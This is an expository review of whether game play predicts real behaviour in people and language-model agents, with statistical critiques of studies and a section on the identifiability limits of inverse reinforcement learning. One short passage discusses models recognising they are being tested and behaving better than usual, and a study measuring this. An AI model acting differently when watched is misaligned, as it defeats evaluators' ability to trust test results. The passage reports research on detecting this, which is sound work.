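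A better test is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating earned more points than defecting in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Defecting in the last round earns more points in the usual game, but here it earned fewer.

Bin Tareaf also used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Normally both get nothing after a rejection. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more than accepting it. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained for reasoning, used 40 as its cutoff. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its cutoff was close to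 the point where people typically start accepting in the ordinary game.

Both studies of changing partners sensibly disguised the game by replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with colours, but a model could still recognise it from the pattern of payoffs. Bin Tareaf separately asked the models to name the games, and whether they could do so didn't predict how they played.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Cobben and colleagues had another model check the written reasoning of ten models for signs that they recognised a test, and it found such signs in only 0.34% of samples. This low rate is reassuring, but a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

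### A procedure for testing a model

For a model that will act in a particular setting, the evidence supports the following checks.

1. Write several stories based on the target setting, with the same incentives but different details and names for the actions. Vary how the instructions present the model's role and the history of play too, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does with four models in the prisoner's dilemma.
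2. Show the payoffs in words, then in words and numbers, then in numbers alone. Multiply the numbers by a constant, and ask the model which outcomes are better for it. Give most weight to the version closest to what the agent will see in use.
3. Repeat the test in every language the agent will use, and swap the order of the options. Test some changes together as well as one at a time, because the effect of Han and colleagues' persona instruction depended on the payoff scale.
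4. Use partners with fixed strategies, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that retaliates and one that changes strategy partway through. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses fixed-strategy partners so that every model faces the same opponents. The change of strategy is worth including because *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) finds that models notice one within a few rounds but adapt less well than people.
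5. Report how often the model cooperates in the first round, and then after each combination of its own and its partner's last moves. Tit for tat and a coin toss both cooperate about half the time against a partner who chooses at random. After a defection, however, tit for tat never cooperates and the coin toss still does so half the time.
6. Include a version in which the textbook answer is wrong. If the model still gives that answer, its choices in the standard game are a poor guide to how it will respond to incentives elsewhere.
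7. Repeat the tests on the exact model that will be used, and again after every update. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds in Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma and Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. Providers also withdraw models, as happened with two of Cobben and colleagues' fifteen before they could re-run them.

A researcher who uses a model to stand in for people also needs human data from at least one condition that was not used to choose the model or its prompt. The researcher should compare the model with people on how behaviour changes between conditions and how much it varies between individuals. Passing all of these checks shows only how the model plays games. Finding out whether its game scores predict how well it works in a team requires studies that measure both.

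## Testing whether behaviour in games predicts behaviour elsewhere

The most direct way to test whether a game predicts behaviour elsewhere is to observe the same people, or the same AI models, in the game and in another setting. If those who cooperate more in one also cooperate more in the other, the game has some predictive value. However, this tests whether individuals rank similarly in both settings, not whether an effect found in the game also occurs in the other setting. For example, drivers might all give way more often when the other car can retaliate, even if the most generous players in the laboratory are not the most generous drivers. A low correlation between the two settings is a serious problem for anyone who wants to select people or models by their game scores, but it doesn't show that a finding about repetition or retaliation fails to carry over.

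### One correlation in forty

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez ran such a test in London in 2012 with 363 people, mostly current and former students. Each participant came to the laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, they reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful things, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven games once each, including the dictator, trust and public goods games. On the third day, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left one at a time.

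Outside the laboratory, a research assistant approached each participant with one of five requests. Of those asked, 88% helped to carry two boxes and 70% lent their phone for a call. The other three requests were for money, and 58% gave to a children's charity, 33% to an environmental charity and 50% to the laboratory's research.

The games produced eight decisions, so there were 40 correlations between a decision and a response to a request. Only one was statistically significant at the 5% level. People who sent more money to their partner in the trust game gave more to the children's charity, with a correlation of 0.54. If decisions in the games were unrelated to responses to the requests, chance alone would produce two significant correlations on average. According to a summary by LSE, the university where the experiment took place, none of the 40 was significant after correction for the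 number of tests.

Earlier studies reported slightly stronger links between games and field behaviour. LSE reports that about a third of their correlations were significant. Wang and Navarro-Martinez give the figure from the published meta-analysis as 39.7%, with an average correlation of 0.14. At that size, the game accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. Even this may be too high, because positive results are easier to publish and most of the earlier studies compared one game with one behaviour.

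The London experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.14. Each request went to between 44 and 73 people, and some roles in the games were played by only half of them. With 59 people, a true correlation of 0.14 would produce a significant result less than one time in five. If all 40 true correlations had been 0.14, roughly five or six results would be expected to be significant. The experiment found only one, but the same people contributed to many of the correlations, so the number of significant results depends a good deal on luck. The experiment is good evidence against a strong general link between games and everyday helpfulness, but it is only weak evidence against a faint link.

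### How much of the problem is noise

A single choice is a poor measure of a person, since someone who is usually generous may be in a hurry that afternoon. Noise of this kind lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between people. If the true correlation between behaviour in a game and behaviour elsewhere is 0.4, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.14. There could therefore be a useful relationship despite the low correlations in earlier studies.

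Researchers in Belgium tested whether behaviour in games predicts everyday behaviour, using many measures of each. They had 178 psychology students play eight versions each of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which four players take from a shared pool and then divide a multiple of whatever is left. The students also completed twelve measures of everyday behaviour, including their willingness to give blood, their past donations and their environmental habits.

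| Average correlation between | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Commons dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version and one behaviour | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Eight versions and one behaviour | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| One version and all behaviours combined | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Eight versions and all behaviours combined | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, combining the versions improved prediction about as much as combining the behaviours. In the public goods game, nearly all the improvement came from combining the behaviours. The games probably differ in this way because a player in the prisoner's dilemma can only cooperate or defect, while a single contribution to a public good already shows how generous a player is. Behaviour in the commons dilemma was a poor predictor however the researchers measured it.

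More rounds can't raise these correlations indefinitely. If any two versions of a game correlate with each other at *ρ* on average, combining *k* of them multiplies the correlation with behaviour by √(*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)). The students' consistency in the prisoner's dilemma implies that *ρ* was about one third. Combining eight versions then raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.28 (a factor of 1.55), but an unlimited number would raise it only to 0.31 (a factor of 1.73). At that limit, the game would account for only about 10% of the variation in the combined measure.

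The Belgian figures may also overstate how well the games predict behaviour. The students described their own behaviour just before they played, and anyone who had just claimed to be generous had a reason to play generously. Navarro-Martínez and Wang (2023) relied less on memory by asking people to reconstruct their days over a 14-day period, and had the same people play three games on seven occasions. Single behaviours again correlated weakly with play in the games, but the games predicted behaviour much better when the researchers combined more behaviours and more rounds.

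Noise in the field measure was probably the larger problem in London too. About two thirds of the correlations between decisions in different games were significant, so people's play was fairly consistent. But each person received only one request, and 88% of those asked to carry a box agreed, which left little variation for any game to predict.

### Which behaviour a game should predict

A game can also fail to predict a behaviour because the two have little in common. Wang and Navarro-Martinez improved their dictator game's predictions of charity donations by adding a recipient in real need, money that the player had earned, and a face-to-face meeting. A few weeks later, the same people received an email about volunteering, and the changes did not improve predictions of who looked at the information. The changes had made the game a better model of donating to charity without making it a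 better measure of kindness in general.

Researchers may be tempted to choose the field behaviour after seeing the results. They can dismiss a failed prediction by saying the game was never meant to cover that behaviour, and can justify almost any success with an analogy. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez found that earlier researchers had linked simple games to shrimp fishing, beer drinking and registering library books.

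In a later meta-analysis, *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) try to settle the choice of real-world settings beforehand, using researchers' expectations rather than correlations as data. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and recorded every real-world setting that each paper connected with its game. Thirty-four papers named at least one. Of these, 32% named social and household interactions, 26% political and social issues, 24% the design of pay and penalties, and 21% charity. They also surveyed experimental economists, who gave broadly similar answers.

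The list is useful because it commits the people who use these games to predictions that could fail, but it offers little help with real-time settings. None of its 22 categories is traffic, and the closest match for a warehouse crew is "group and team dynamics", which three papers mentioned, all of them about public goods games. Experts' agreement that a game should predict something is also not evidence that it does.

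### Forty-one models and 17,388 science projects

Researchers can run a language model through thousands of games and tasks, which makes noise much easier to reduce. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games and then ran the same models on 17,388 simulated science projects.

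In each project, four teams worked in sequence to prepare a dataset, build a statistical model, evaluate it and write a report. Each team had two or three agents, and all the agents in a project ran on the same language model. They shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the project failed if the money ran out before the report was complete. The data were synthetic, so the researchers knew what a good report should find. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini graded each report for accuracy, quality and completeness, each scored from 0 to 1 in the analysis.

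The table shows how much each outcome changed, on average, when a model's game score was one standard deviation higher and the other variables in the regression stayed the same. In the collective-risk game, players may lose their savings if the group contributes too little.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
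| Units withdrawn in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Amount taken from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| The same, when players can punish | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contribution to the group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Contribution in a collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Every 95% interval excludes zero except the one for +0.043. Models that withdrew less in the O-ring game did better on all three outcomes. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and of lower quality. Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative disposition can be measured and is distinct from general ability, and that games could be a quick way to screen models. One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science project.

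The signs of the coefficients don't support a simple rule that cooperative models make better teams. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. The two common-pool scores are also hard to interpret separately. They come from nearly the same game, yet their coefficients for quality are large and opposite. This often happens when two predictors in a regression rise and fall together, because their separate effects are then hard to estimate. For a model one standard deviation higher on both, the predicted change in quality is only 0.131. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as evidence that models differ in how they respond to punishment. That is possible, but directly measuring how much each model changes between the two games would be a better test.

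### Is low withdrawal a sign of cooperation?

The O-ring result is the most consistent of the six. In the O-ring game, ten players in two teams of five share a pool of 200 units. Each player withdraws between 0 and 10 units and loses one point per unit. The units improve the quality of the player's own work. A team's output depends on the product of its members' quality, so if one member's quality is zero, the team's output is zero. Withdrawals also deplete the pool, which lowers both teams' output. Every player receives 20 points if both teams reach an output of 50.

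If everyone withdraws *w* units, each team produces

1000 × (1 − *w*/20) × (*w*/10)⁵.

At five units each, this is about 23 and both teams fail. At six, it is about 54 and both succeed, leaving each player with 14 points. At ten, they succeed easily but keep only 10 points each. Withdrawing less is therefore better for the group only down to six units, and below that both teams fail. The regression fits a straight line, so it treats a fall from six to two the same as a fall from ten to six.

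Withdrawing ten units isn't selfish, because each unit reduces the player's own payoff. A model might do it to insure against a weak teammate, or because it hasn't worked out how much the team needs. Kumar and colleagues report that small models tended to make extreme choices whatever the game. Some put in nearly the maximum effort in the weakest-link game, took nearly the maximum from the common pool, and contributed 8.7 to 9.8 tokens a round in the collective-risk game, where about one was enough. A model that favours high numbers will look cooperative in the first game, greedy in the second and wasteful in the third. The scores may partly measure how well a model understands a payoff rule, an ability that would also help it analyse data.

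Kumar and colleagues tried to separate cooperation from ability by including three benchmark scores in the regression, along with model size and whether the model was a "thinking" variant. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. These controls are sensible, but none of the benchmarks measures planning under a shared budget, which both the O-ring game and the science projects require.

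### How much 41 models can show

The 17,388 projects came from 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, and the regression treats each combination as one observation. But a model's game scores are the same in all its projects, so each model provides only one example of how a pattern of play goes with quality of work, however many reports it writes. Kumar and colleagues recognise that the scores vary only between models, and they describe their results as associations rather than causes.

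Their published equation doesn't fully allow for this. It predicts each outcome from the six game scores, the five measures of ability and the working conditions, with an error term for each observation but no separate term for each model. Suppose one model often leaves out the methods section, for reasons unrelated to anything in the regression. Its reports will share that fault, but the equation treats them as independent evidence. Kumar and colleagues did include a term for each model in their regression for the games themselves.

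A standard formula gives a rough correction to the intervals. If each model contributes *m* observations, and a share *ρ* of the unexplained variation is common to all of a model's observations, the intervals should be about √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) times as wide. Here *m* is about 85 on average. The weakest-link estimate for accuracy is +0.019, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.030. That interval would include zero if it were about 1.7 times as wide, which requires a *ρ* of just over 2%. The interval for the O-ring estimate for accuracy would include zero if *ρ* were about 20%, while those for the O-ring estimates for quality and completeness would exclude zero even if *ρ* were 100%.

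The O-ring result therefore looks much more robust than the weakest-link result, but the formula assumes that every model contributes equally and that the estimates don't change. In fact, Gemma 4 31B, one of the strongest models on the benchmarks, contributed only 6 combinations, while a small Granite model contributed 179. Adding a term for each model would give the less-used models more influence, which could raise or lower the estimates.

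With so few models, a regression can also appear to explain a lot by chance. Kumar and colleagues' regression has eleven predictors that describe the model. Eleven columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 11/40 (about 28%) of the variation between 41 models' average results. The best protection is to test the regression on models that weren't used to fit it, and they report no such test. They also report the fit only for the full set of predictors, which doesn't show how much the game scores add to what the benchmarks already predict.

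The main analysis estimates each model's disposition and the science results together, so the science results could influence the scores that are supposed to predict them. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues report an analysis in the appendix that first estimates the dispositions from the games alone, then uses them to predict the science results. Most results kept their sign and remained significant, including all three for the O-ring game. The negative link between weakest-link effort and completeness shrank from −0.096 to −0.022, and its interval then included zero. For quality, the share of variation explained fell from 53% to 41%, which suggests that the joint analysis had made the scores look more predictive than they were. The two-step analysis still has no term for each model.

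The weakest-link effect on accuracy is also small. If the grader's five-point scale maps evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, the effect of +0.019 is less than a tenth of a point. The grader differed from human experts by an average of 0.76 points on accuracy, and its accuracy grades correlated at only 0.59 with those of a second AI grader. Random grading errors average out over thousands of reports, but a bias toward certain models' writing styles would not.

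Kumar and colleagues ran some games and some projects with a prompt that told the agents to consider what others were thinking. This part of the experiment avoids the shortage of models because each model can be compared with itself, with and without the prompt. In the games, the prompt brought play closer to the best outcome for the group. The effect carried over to one of three outcomes in the science projects, where the prompt raised completeness by 0.023 but had no clear effect on quality or accuracy.

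### New partners and new situations

Every team in these projects, and every group in the games, consisted of copies of one model. A model that works well with copies of itself may do badly with unfamiliar partners, as the mixed teams in OpenSocialJax showed. Tests meant to predict the behaviour of AI systems that will work with many partners should therefore include unfamiliar ones.

For the Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, entrants designed language-model agents to bargain, coordinate or organise collective action in a simulated world described in text. The organisers then scored the agents in situations and with partners that the entrants had not seen. They found a large gap between what the agents could do and what reliable cooperation would require, especially where an agent had to persuade others or enforce a norm. A contest like this measures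 whether cooperative skill carries over to new situations, but not whether scores in a simple matrix game would predict which agents cooperate well there.

The International AI Negotiation Competition came closer to Axelrod's method, and its organisers draw that parallel. Participants wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which took part in more than 180,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Warm agents tended to do better, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value. These findings are more useful than the name of a winner, since Axelrod's second tournament could easily have had a different winner. But each agent took part in many negotiations, so the strength of the evidence about warmth depends on the number of different agents, not the number of negotiations. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, and those who chose warmth may have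 written better instructions in other ways.

### Designing a predictive test

Suppose a warehouse operator wants to know whether a game can identify which language models will share charging points considerately when they direct robots. The operator should first write down a prediction, for example that models which take less from a common pool in the game will keep other robots waiting for less time. The operator should also specify the game score, the outcome, the expected direction, the smallest difference that would change the choice of model, and the method of analysis. Six games and three outcomes give 18 possible relationships, and about one of them will be significant at the 5% level by chance even if none is real.

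Both measurements need to be repeated under varied conditions. The games need several versions with different payoffs, because a hundred runs of one version measure the model's response to that version very precisely but are little help in predicting its response to others. The warehouse tests need different layouts, workloads and partners, including people. Kumar and colleagues found that about 20 simulations were enough for a reliable score in each of their games. Beyond that point, the operator gains more by adding models than by running the same ones again.

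The operator should then reserve some layouts and some models, and use neither while developing the prediction. Model families should be reserved whole. Ten of Kumar and colleagues' 41 models belong to the Qwen3 family, and several are the same model with its thinking mode on or off. The test is too easy if one member of such a pair is used to fit the regression and the other to test it.

A game score may predict waiting times only because it reflects general ability. To check this, the operator can first predict waiting times in the reserved cases from model size, general benchmarks and a short single-agent planning task, then add the game score and see whether the errors shrink. If they do not, the game score adds no predictive information beyond those measures, however strongly it correlates with waiting times. The game may still be worth using if it costs less than the other tests, but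 the operator should then describe it as a test of ability rather than cooperation.

Testing more models or people makes it possible to detect weaker relationships. With 41 models, a simple correlation must exceed about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level, or about 0.36 if the regression also holds ten other measures constant. If the true correlation is 0.31, the simple test will detect it only about half the time. The true correlation has to be about 0.43 for an 80% chance of detection. A study needs about 100 people to have that same chance of detecting the 0.28 correlation that the Belgian researchers found with combined measures, and about 400 to detect the 0.14 typical of earlier field studies.

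To test whether an effect carries over from the games, such as retaliation making staff more considerate towards robots, the operator would need to vary the robots' behaviour rather than compare different models. It could randomly assign some crews to robots that always give way and others to robots that stop giving way to anyone who repeatedly blocks them. If the effect carries over, the second group will block the robots less often. Because people in a crew influence one another, the sample size is the number of crews.

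## Inferring one person's preferences from behaviour

To program the automated car to serve the driver's interests, its designers would need to know what she has at stake at the motorway merge, which is not written down. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could supply this information. The simplest case is a single person whose surroundings don't respond to her, such as a driver planning a route or a worker walking through an empty warehouse. Even this case is hard, and its difficulties remain when other people and machines do respond.

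### What the inference needs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a record of the states a person was in and what she did in each. It also requires a description of the environment, including the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new state, and the discount factor for later rewards. Finally, it requires a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs turn into actions. If the human model *f* turns a reward function *R* into a policy, and the person follows the policy *π*, the answer is the set of all *R* for which *f*(*R*) = *π*, which is usually large.

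Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the human models behind most IRL methods:

- Optimality: the person always takes a best action.
- Noisy choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality: the person takes better actions more often, but sometimes takes worse ones.
- Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

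Assuming that a person acts optimally leaves the most possible preferences open, because if every outcome has a reward of zero, all behaviour is optimal and any record fits. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, mention this problem and show what can go wrong when the record has gaps. They simulated 20 journeys across a six-by-six grid, half by a traveller who liked grass and half by one who liked rocks. Their method had to infer both travellers' preferences and which tiles were forbidden. It correctly marked the water tiles as forbidden, but it did the same to several ordinary tiles that neither traveller had visited. Similarly, a worker who never enters one aisle may be avoiding it or may have no errands there.

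### A choice made 73% of the time

In the noisy-choice model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(*b* × value). The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it, and *b* measures how reliably she picks the better option. If *b* is zero she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always chooses the best action. With two options, A and B, the model simplifies to

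ln(*P*(A)/*P*(B)) = *b* × (value of A − value of B).

Suppose a worker takes route A rather than route B 73% of the time. The product of *b* and the value gap is then ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. This fits a slight preference with careful choices (a gap of 0.1 and *b* of 10) just as well as a strong preference with careless choices (a gap of 10 and *b* of 0.1).

More data of the same kind won't settle which is right. The 95% interval for the product runs from about 0.55 to 1.44 with 100 choices, and from about 0.95 to 1.04 with 10,000. The estimate of the product becomes more precise, but *b* and the gap still can't be estimated separately. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether this kind of data could single out one answer, however much of it researchers collected.

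Suppose the worker is now in a hurry and takes route A only 60% of the time. The product falls to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A researcher who holds *b* at 1 will conclude that the value gap has fallen from 1 to 0.4, although the worker's preferences are unchanged and the worker has only become less careful. Some of the brief defections in Friedman and Oprea's continuous-time games looked like slips of this kind.

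A wrong value of *b* does harm mainly when the size of the error differs between situations. If *b* were wrong by the same factor everywhere, all the estimated differences in value would shrink or grow together. Suppose a driver planning a trip at home picks the shorter of two routes 65% of the time, but picks the larger of two gaps in traffic 60% of the time when under time pressure. With *b* set to 1 for both choices, the shorter route is estimated to be worth 0.62 more to her than the longer one, and the larger gap 0.4 more than the smaller one. But if she would pick the larger gap 73% of the time when she had time to think, it is worth 1 more. A navigation assistant that used the first estimates would send her by a shorter route with tighter merges, against her preferences.

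### Different rewards, same behaviour

Knowing *b* would still not identify a single reward function. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a change to the rewards, called potential shaping, that leaves the best behaviour the same. Choose any number *Φ*(*s*) for each state and define

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*),

where *γ* is the discount factor. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, apart from −*Φ* of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does.

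For example, let *Φ* be 5 at the midpoint of a warehouse and 0 elsewhere, and let *γ* be 0.9. Arriving at the midpoint adds 4.5 to a worker's reward, and leaving one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. Passing through therefore doesn't change her total reward, so an observer can't tell whether she enjoys reaching the midpoint and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about it.

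Different rewards for an action's possible outcomes can also lead to the same behaviour if their average is the same. Suppose that when a driver pushes into a gap, the car behind has to brake hard one time in ten. She may lose 10 whenever the other car brakes hard, or she may lose 1 every time she pushes in. Her average loss is 1 in both cases, so she will behave the same way.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only in these two ways and by a positive scaling factor. If the noisy-choice model and the description of the environment are correct, IRL with unlimited data will find a reward function that ranks every policy correctly in that environment.

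That guarantee doesn't extend to new environments. On a wet road, the car behind may have to brake hard half the time. Pushing in then reduces reward by 5 on average under the driver's first reward function but still by 1 under the second, so the same dry-road record is consistent with very different predictions. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If *γ* is 0.99 in the warehouse example, the invented rewards no longer cancel, and passing through the midpoint appears to reduce reward by 0.45.

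### Preferences or mistakes?

So far the form of the human model has been fixed, with at most *b* unknown. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer from behaviour without knowing anything about how rational the person is. They represent a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *π* = *p*(*R*).

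A driver who always gives way may want to give way and be good at getting what she wants. She may hate giving way but always choose the worst option by her own standards. Or she may want nothing in particular and give way out of habit. All three accounts fit her behaviour perfectly. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the observed policy.

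Scientists often deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function, and they find that this preference doesn't help. Any sensible account of a person has a reversed version, in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the lowest total instead of the highest. The reversed version predicts the same behaviour and needs only a slightly different program. An assistant built on it would work against what the person wants.

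They also argue that a sensible account is probably longer than the silly ones, since it has to describe people's actual biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers influenced how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument about length is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But the problem remains even if the conjecture is false, because the reversed account is about as simple as the sensible one in any reasonable language.

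People would reject the reversed account of the driver because they already assume that others roughly pursue what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. An observer can't derive them from behaviour alone, but people seem to share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. A researcher therefore has to state such an assumption openly, for instance that people usually choose what they prefer when the choice is easy and they have time.

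### Gathering other evidence

One response is to observe the person in several environments. Records from dry and wet roads would distinguish the driver who minds hard braking from the one who minds pushing in. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that observing optimal behaviour across a wide enough class of environments removes this kind of ambiguity. However, adding environments cannot rule out the reversed account, because it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible one in all of them.

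Economists have long done something similar by watching how purchases change with prices. Suppose a shopper buys three pears when pears cost £2 and apples £1, and three apples when the prices are swapped. Each time she spends £6, and the other basket would have cost £3. If she always prefers more fruit to less, no single set of preferences explains both purchases. Afriat's theorem gives a complete test for such contradictions and, when there are none, a way to construct preferences that fit the purchases. Krishnamurthy (2025) presents the theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

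Even when a person's choices pass the test, many possible preferences fit them. Any change to the numbers that keeps the options in the same order will fit equally well, so Krishnamurthy recommends estimating the whole set of possible preferences and making predictions from it. A perfectly consistent chooser reveals which option she prefers but not by how much. In the noisy-choice model, an observer can infer the size of a preference only from how often she chooses against it. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite a related result by Chan and colleagues that an irrational person's behaviour can be more informative than that of someone who acts optimally, provided the observer knows what type of irrationality the person has.

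The researcher can also ask people about their preferences directly. A driver could say how many minutes of delay she would accept for a wider gap, and her answer wouldn't depend on how carefully she chooses in a hurry. This assumes that she answers honestly and knows what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their values change with the order of the questions, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Researchers should therefore vary the order and wording of their questions and check whether the answers stay the same.

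Researchers can also calibrate the human model on a task with a known goal. Suppose the researcher pays the worker one point more for route A than for route B, and the worker, still hurrying, takes A only 60% of the time. Then *b* is about 0.4 per point under time pressure. Dividing the product of 0.4 from her unpaid, hurried choices by this *b* gives the correct value gap of 1. The known payoff supplies the missing information, but the method assumes that the points are all she cares about and that *b* is the same in both tasks. Hong and colleagues also mention an attempt to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks, whose conclusion was that this is difficult without prior knowledge.

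### How wrong can the human model be?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate worked out when inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model and unlimited data still recovers a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and when that function also ranks all other policies correctly.

| Error in the assumptions | Best policies guaranteed? | Full ranking guaranteed? |
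|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice with the wrong *b*, by the same factor everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy choice assumed, but the noise has another form, with the best action still the likeliest | Yes | No |
| Optimality assumed, but the person sometimes errs | No | No |
| Wrong discount factor | No | No |
| Wrong chances of moving between states | No | No |

The driver under time pressure belongs in the second row. She still picks the larger gap and the shorter route more often than not, so the researcher correctly infers that she likes having both best. The researcher's mistake is about the two compromises, in which she gets only the larger gap or only the shorter route. This mistake wouldn't affect an assistant that can always offer her both, but it could mislead one that has to make trade-offs.

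The discount factor is a more surprising weakness, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. But these results require the recovered policies to be exactly right. Skalse and Abate expect a nearly correct discount factor to give nearly correct policies, though they left this to later work.

Hong and colleagues studied how error in the human model affects error in the inferred reward. They first show that, for any task with continuous actions, any human model and any record of behaviour, the person's true behaviour could be arbitrarily close to the model and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Their construction alters the person's tendencies only at the exact actions in the record. They think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, and real behaviour does usually vary more smoothly than that.

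Their second result assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that as the reward for something rises steadily, an action that has become less popular doesn't become popular again. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most (2/*c*) × *D*. *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's choice probabilities are from the true ones, and *c* describes how sharply the observed choices distinguish between reward functions.

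The guarantee allows a large error in the inferred gap even when the divergence is small. In the worker's case, the model predicts 73% and the truth is 60%, a divergence of only 0.04, yet the inferred gap is wrong by 0.6. Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving the maximum error it allows requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. With two options and *b* at 1, *c* can be no larger than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the preferred option. This limit is about 0.2 at 73% but 0.01 at 99%, so the bound limits the error very little for people who almost always make the same choice.

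Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on small grid worlds and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated biases and for a bias they derived from real players.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the numbers greatly but doesn't change the ranking of policies. Conversely, two reward functions with tiny values can be almost equal numerically but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions give the same ranking. They conclude that, by this measure, very mild errors in the model of human behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred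 reward function.

The general theory shows that this can happen, but Hong and colleagues' experiments show that it doesn't always. A researcher can't tell from the theory which case applies to a particular driver or warehouse, so the practical course is to repeat the inference with several plausible human models and see whether the resulting decision changes.

### Why calibration in simple games may not carry over

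Simple games seem ideal for calibration because the experimenter sets the payoffs. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested whether one set of parameters can describe how people play them. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in 2,416 two-by-two games. Each person played each of 20 games once, with a new partner every time and no feedback.

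Zhu and colleagues compared several models of players' choices with a neural network trained to predict those choices. They scored each model from 0% for random guessing to 100% for matching the network. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model with noisy choice, risk aversion and one step of reasoning about the partner scored 82% with the same parameters in every game. The score rose to 97% when the depth of reasoning, the player's own noise and the player's beliefs about the partner's noise could all vary by game, and to 96% when only the two kinds of noise could vary.

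The equivalent of *b* in this model sets the player's own noise, and it was the more important of the two. People responded less strongly to differences in expected payoff in games that were harder to work out, for example because they required more steps of reasoning or awkward trade-offs between the options. A *b* from an easy game can therefore be wrong for a difficult one, even if both games have two choices and visible payoffs. As with the hurried worker, a preference looks weaker because the decision is harder.

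Zhu and colleagues combined the features that predicted noise into a complexity index. In a second experiment, with 500 new games and 1,008 people, the index correlated with response time (0.23) and with how unsure people felt about their choices (0.24). Both correlations suggest that the index captures difficulty, though each accounts for only about 5% of the variation between games.

Some of the apparent noise may also reflect preferences. The index includes how unequal the payoffs are, and the models count only a player's own payoff. Someone who gives up points to avoid an unfair result would therefore appear to have made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises here, even though the payoffs in the experiment are supposedly known.

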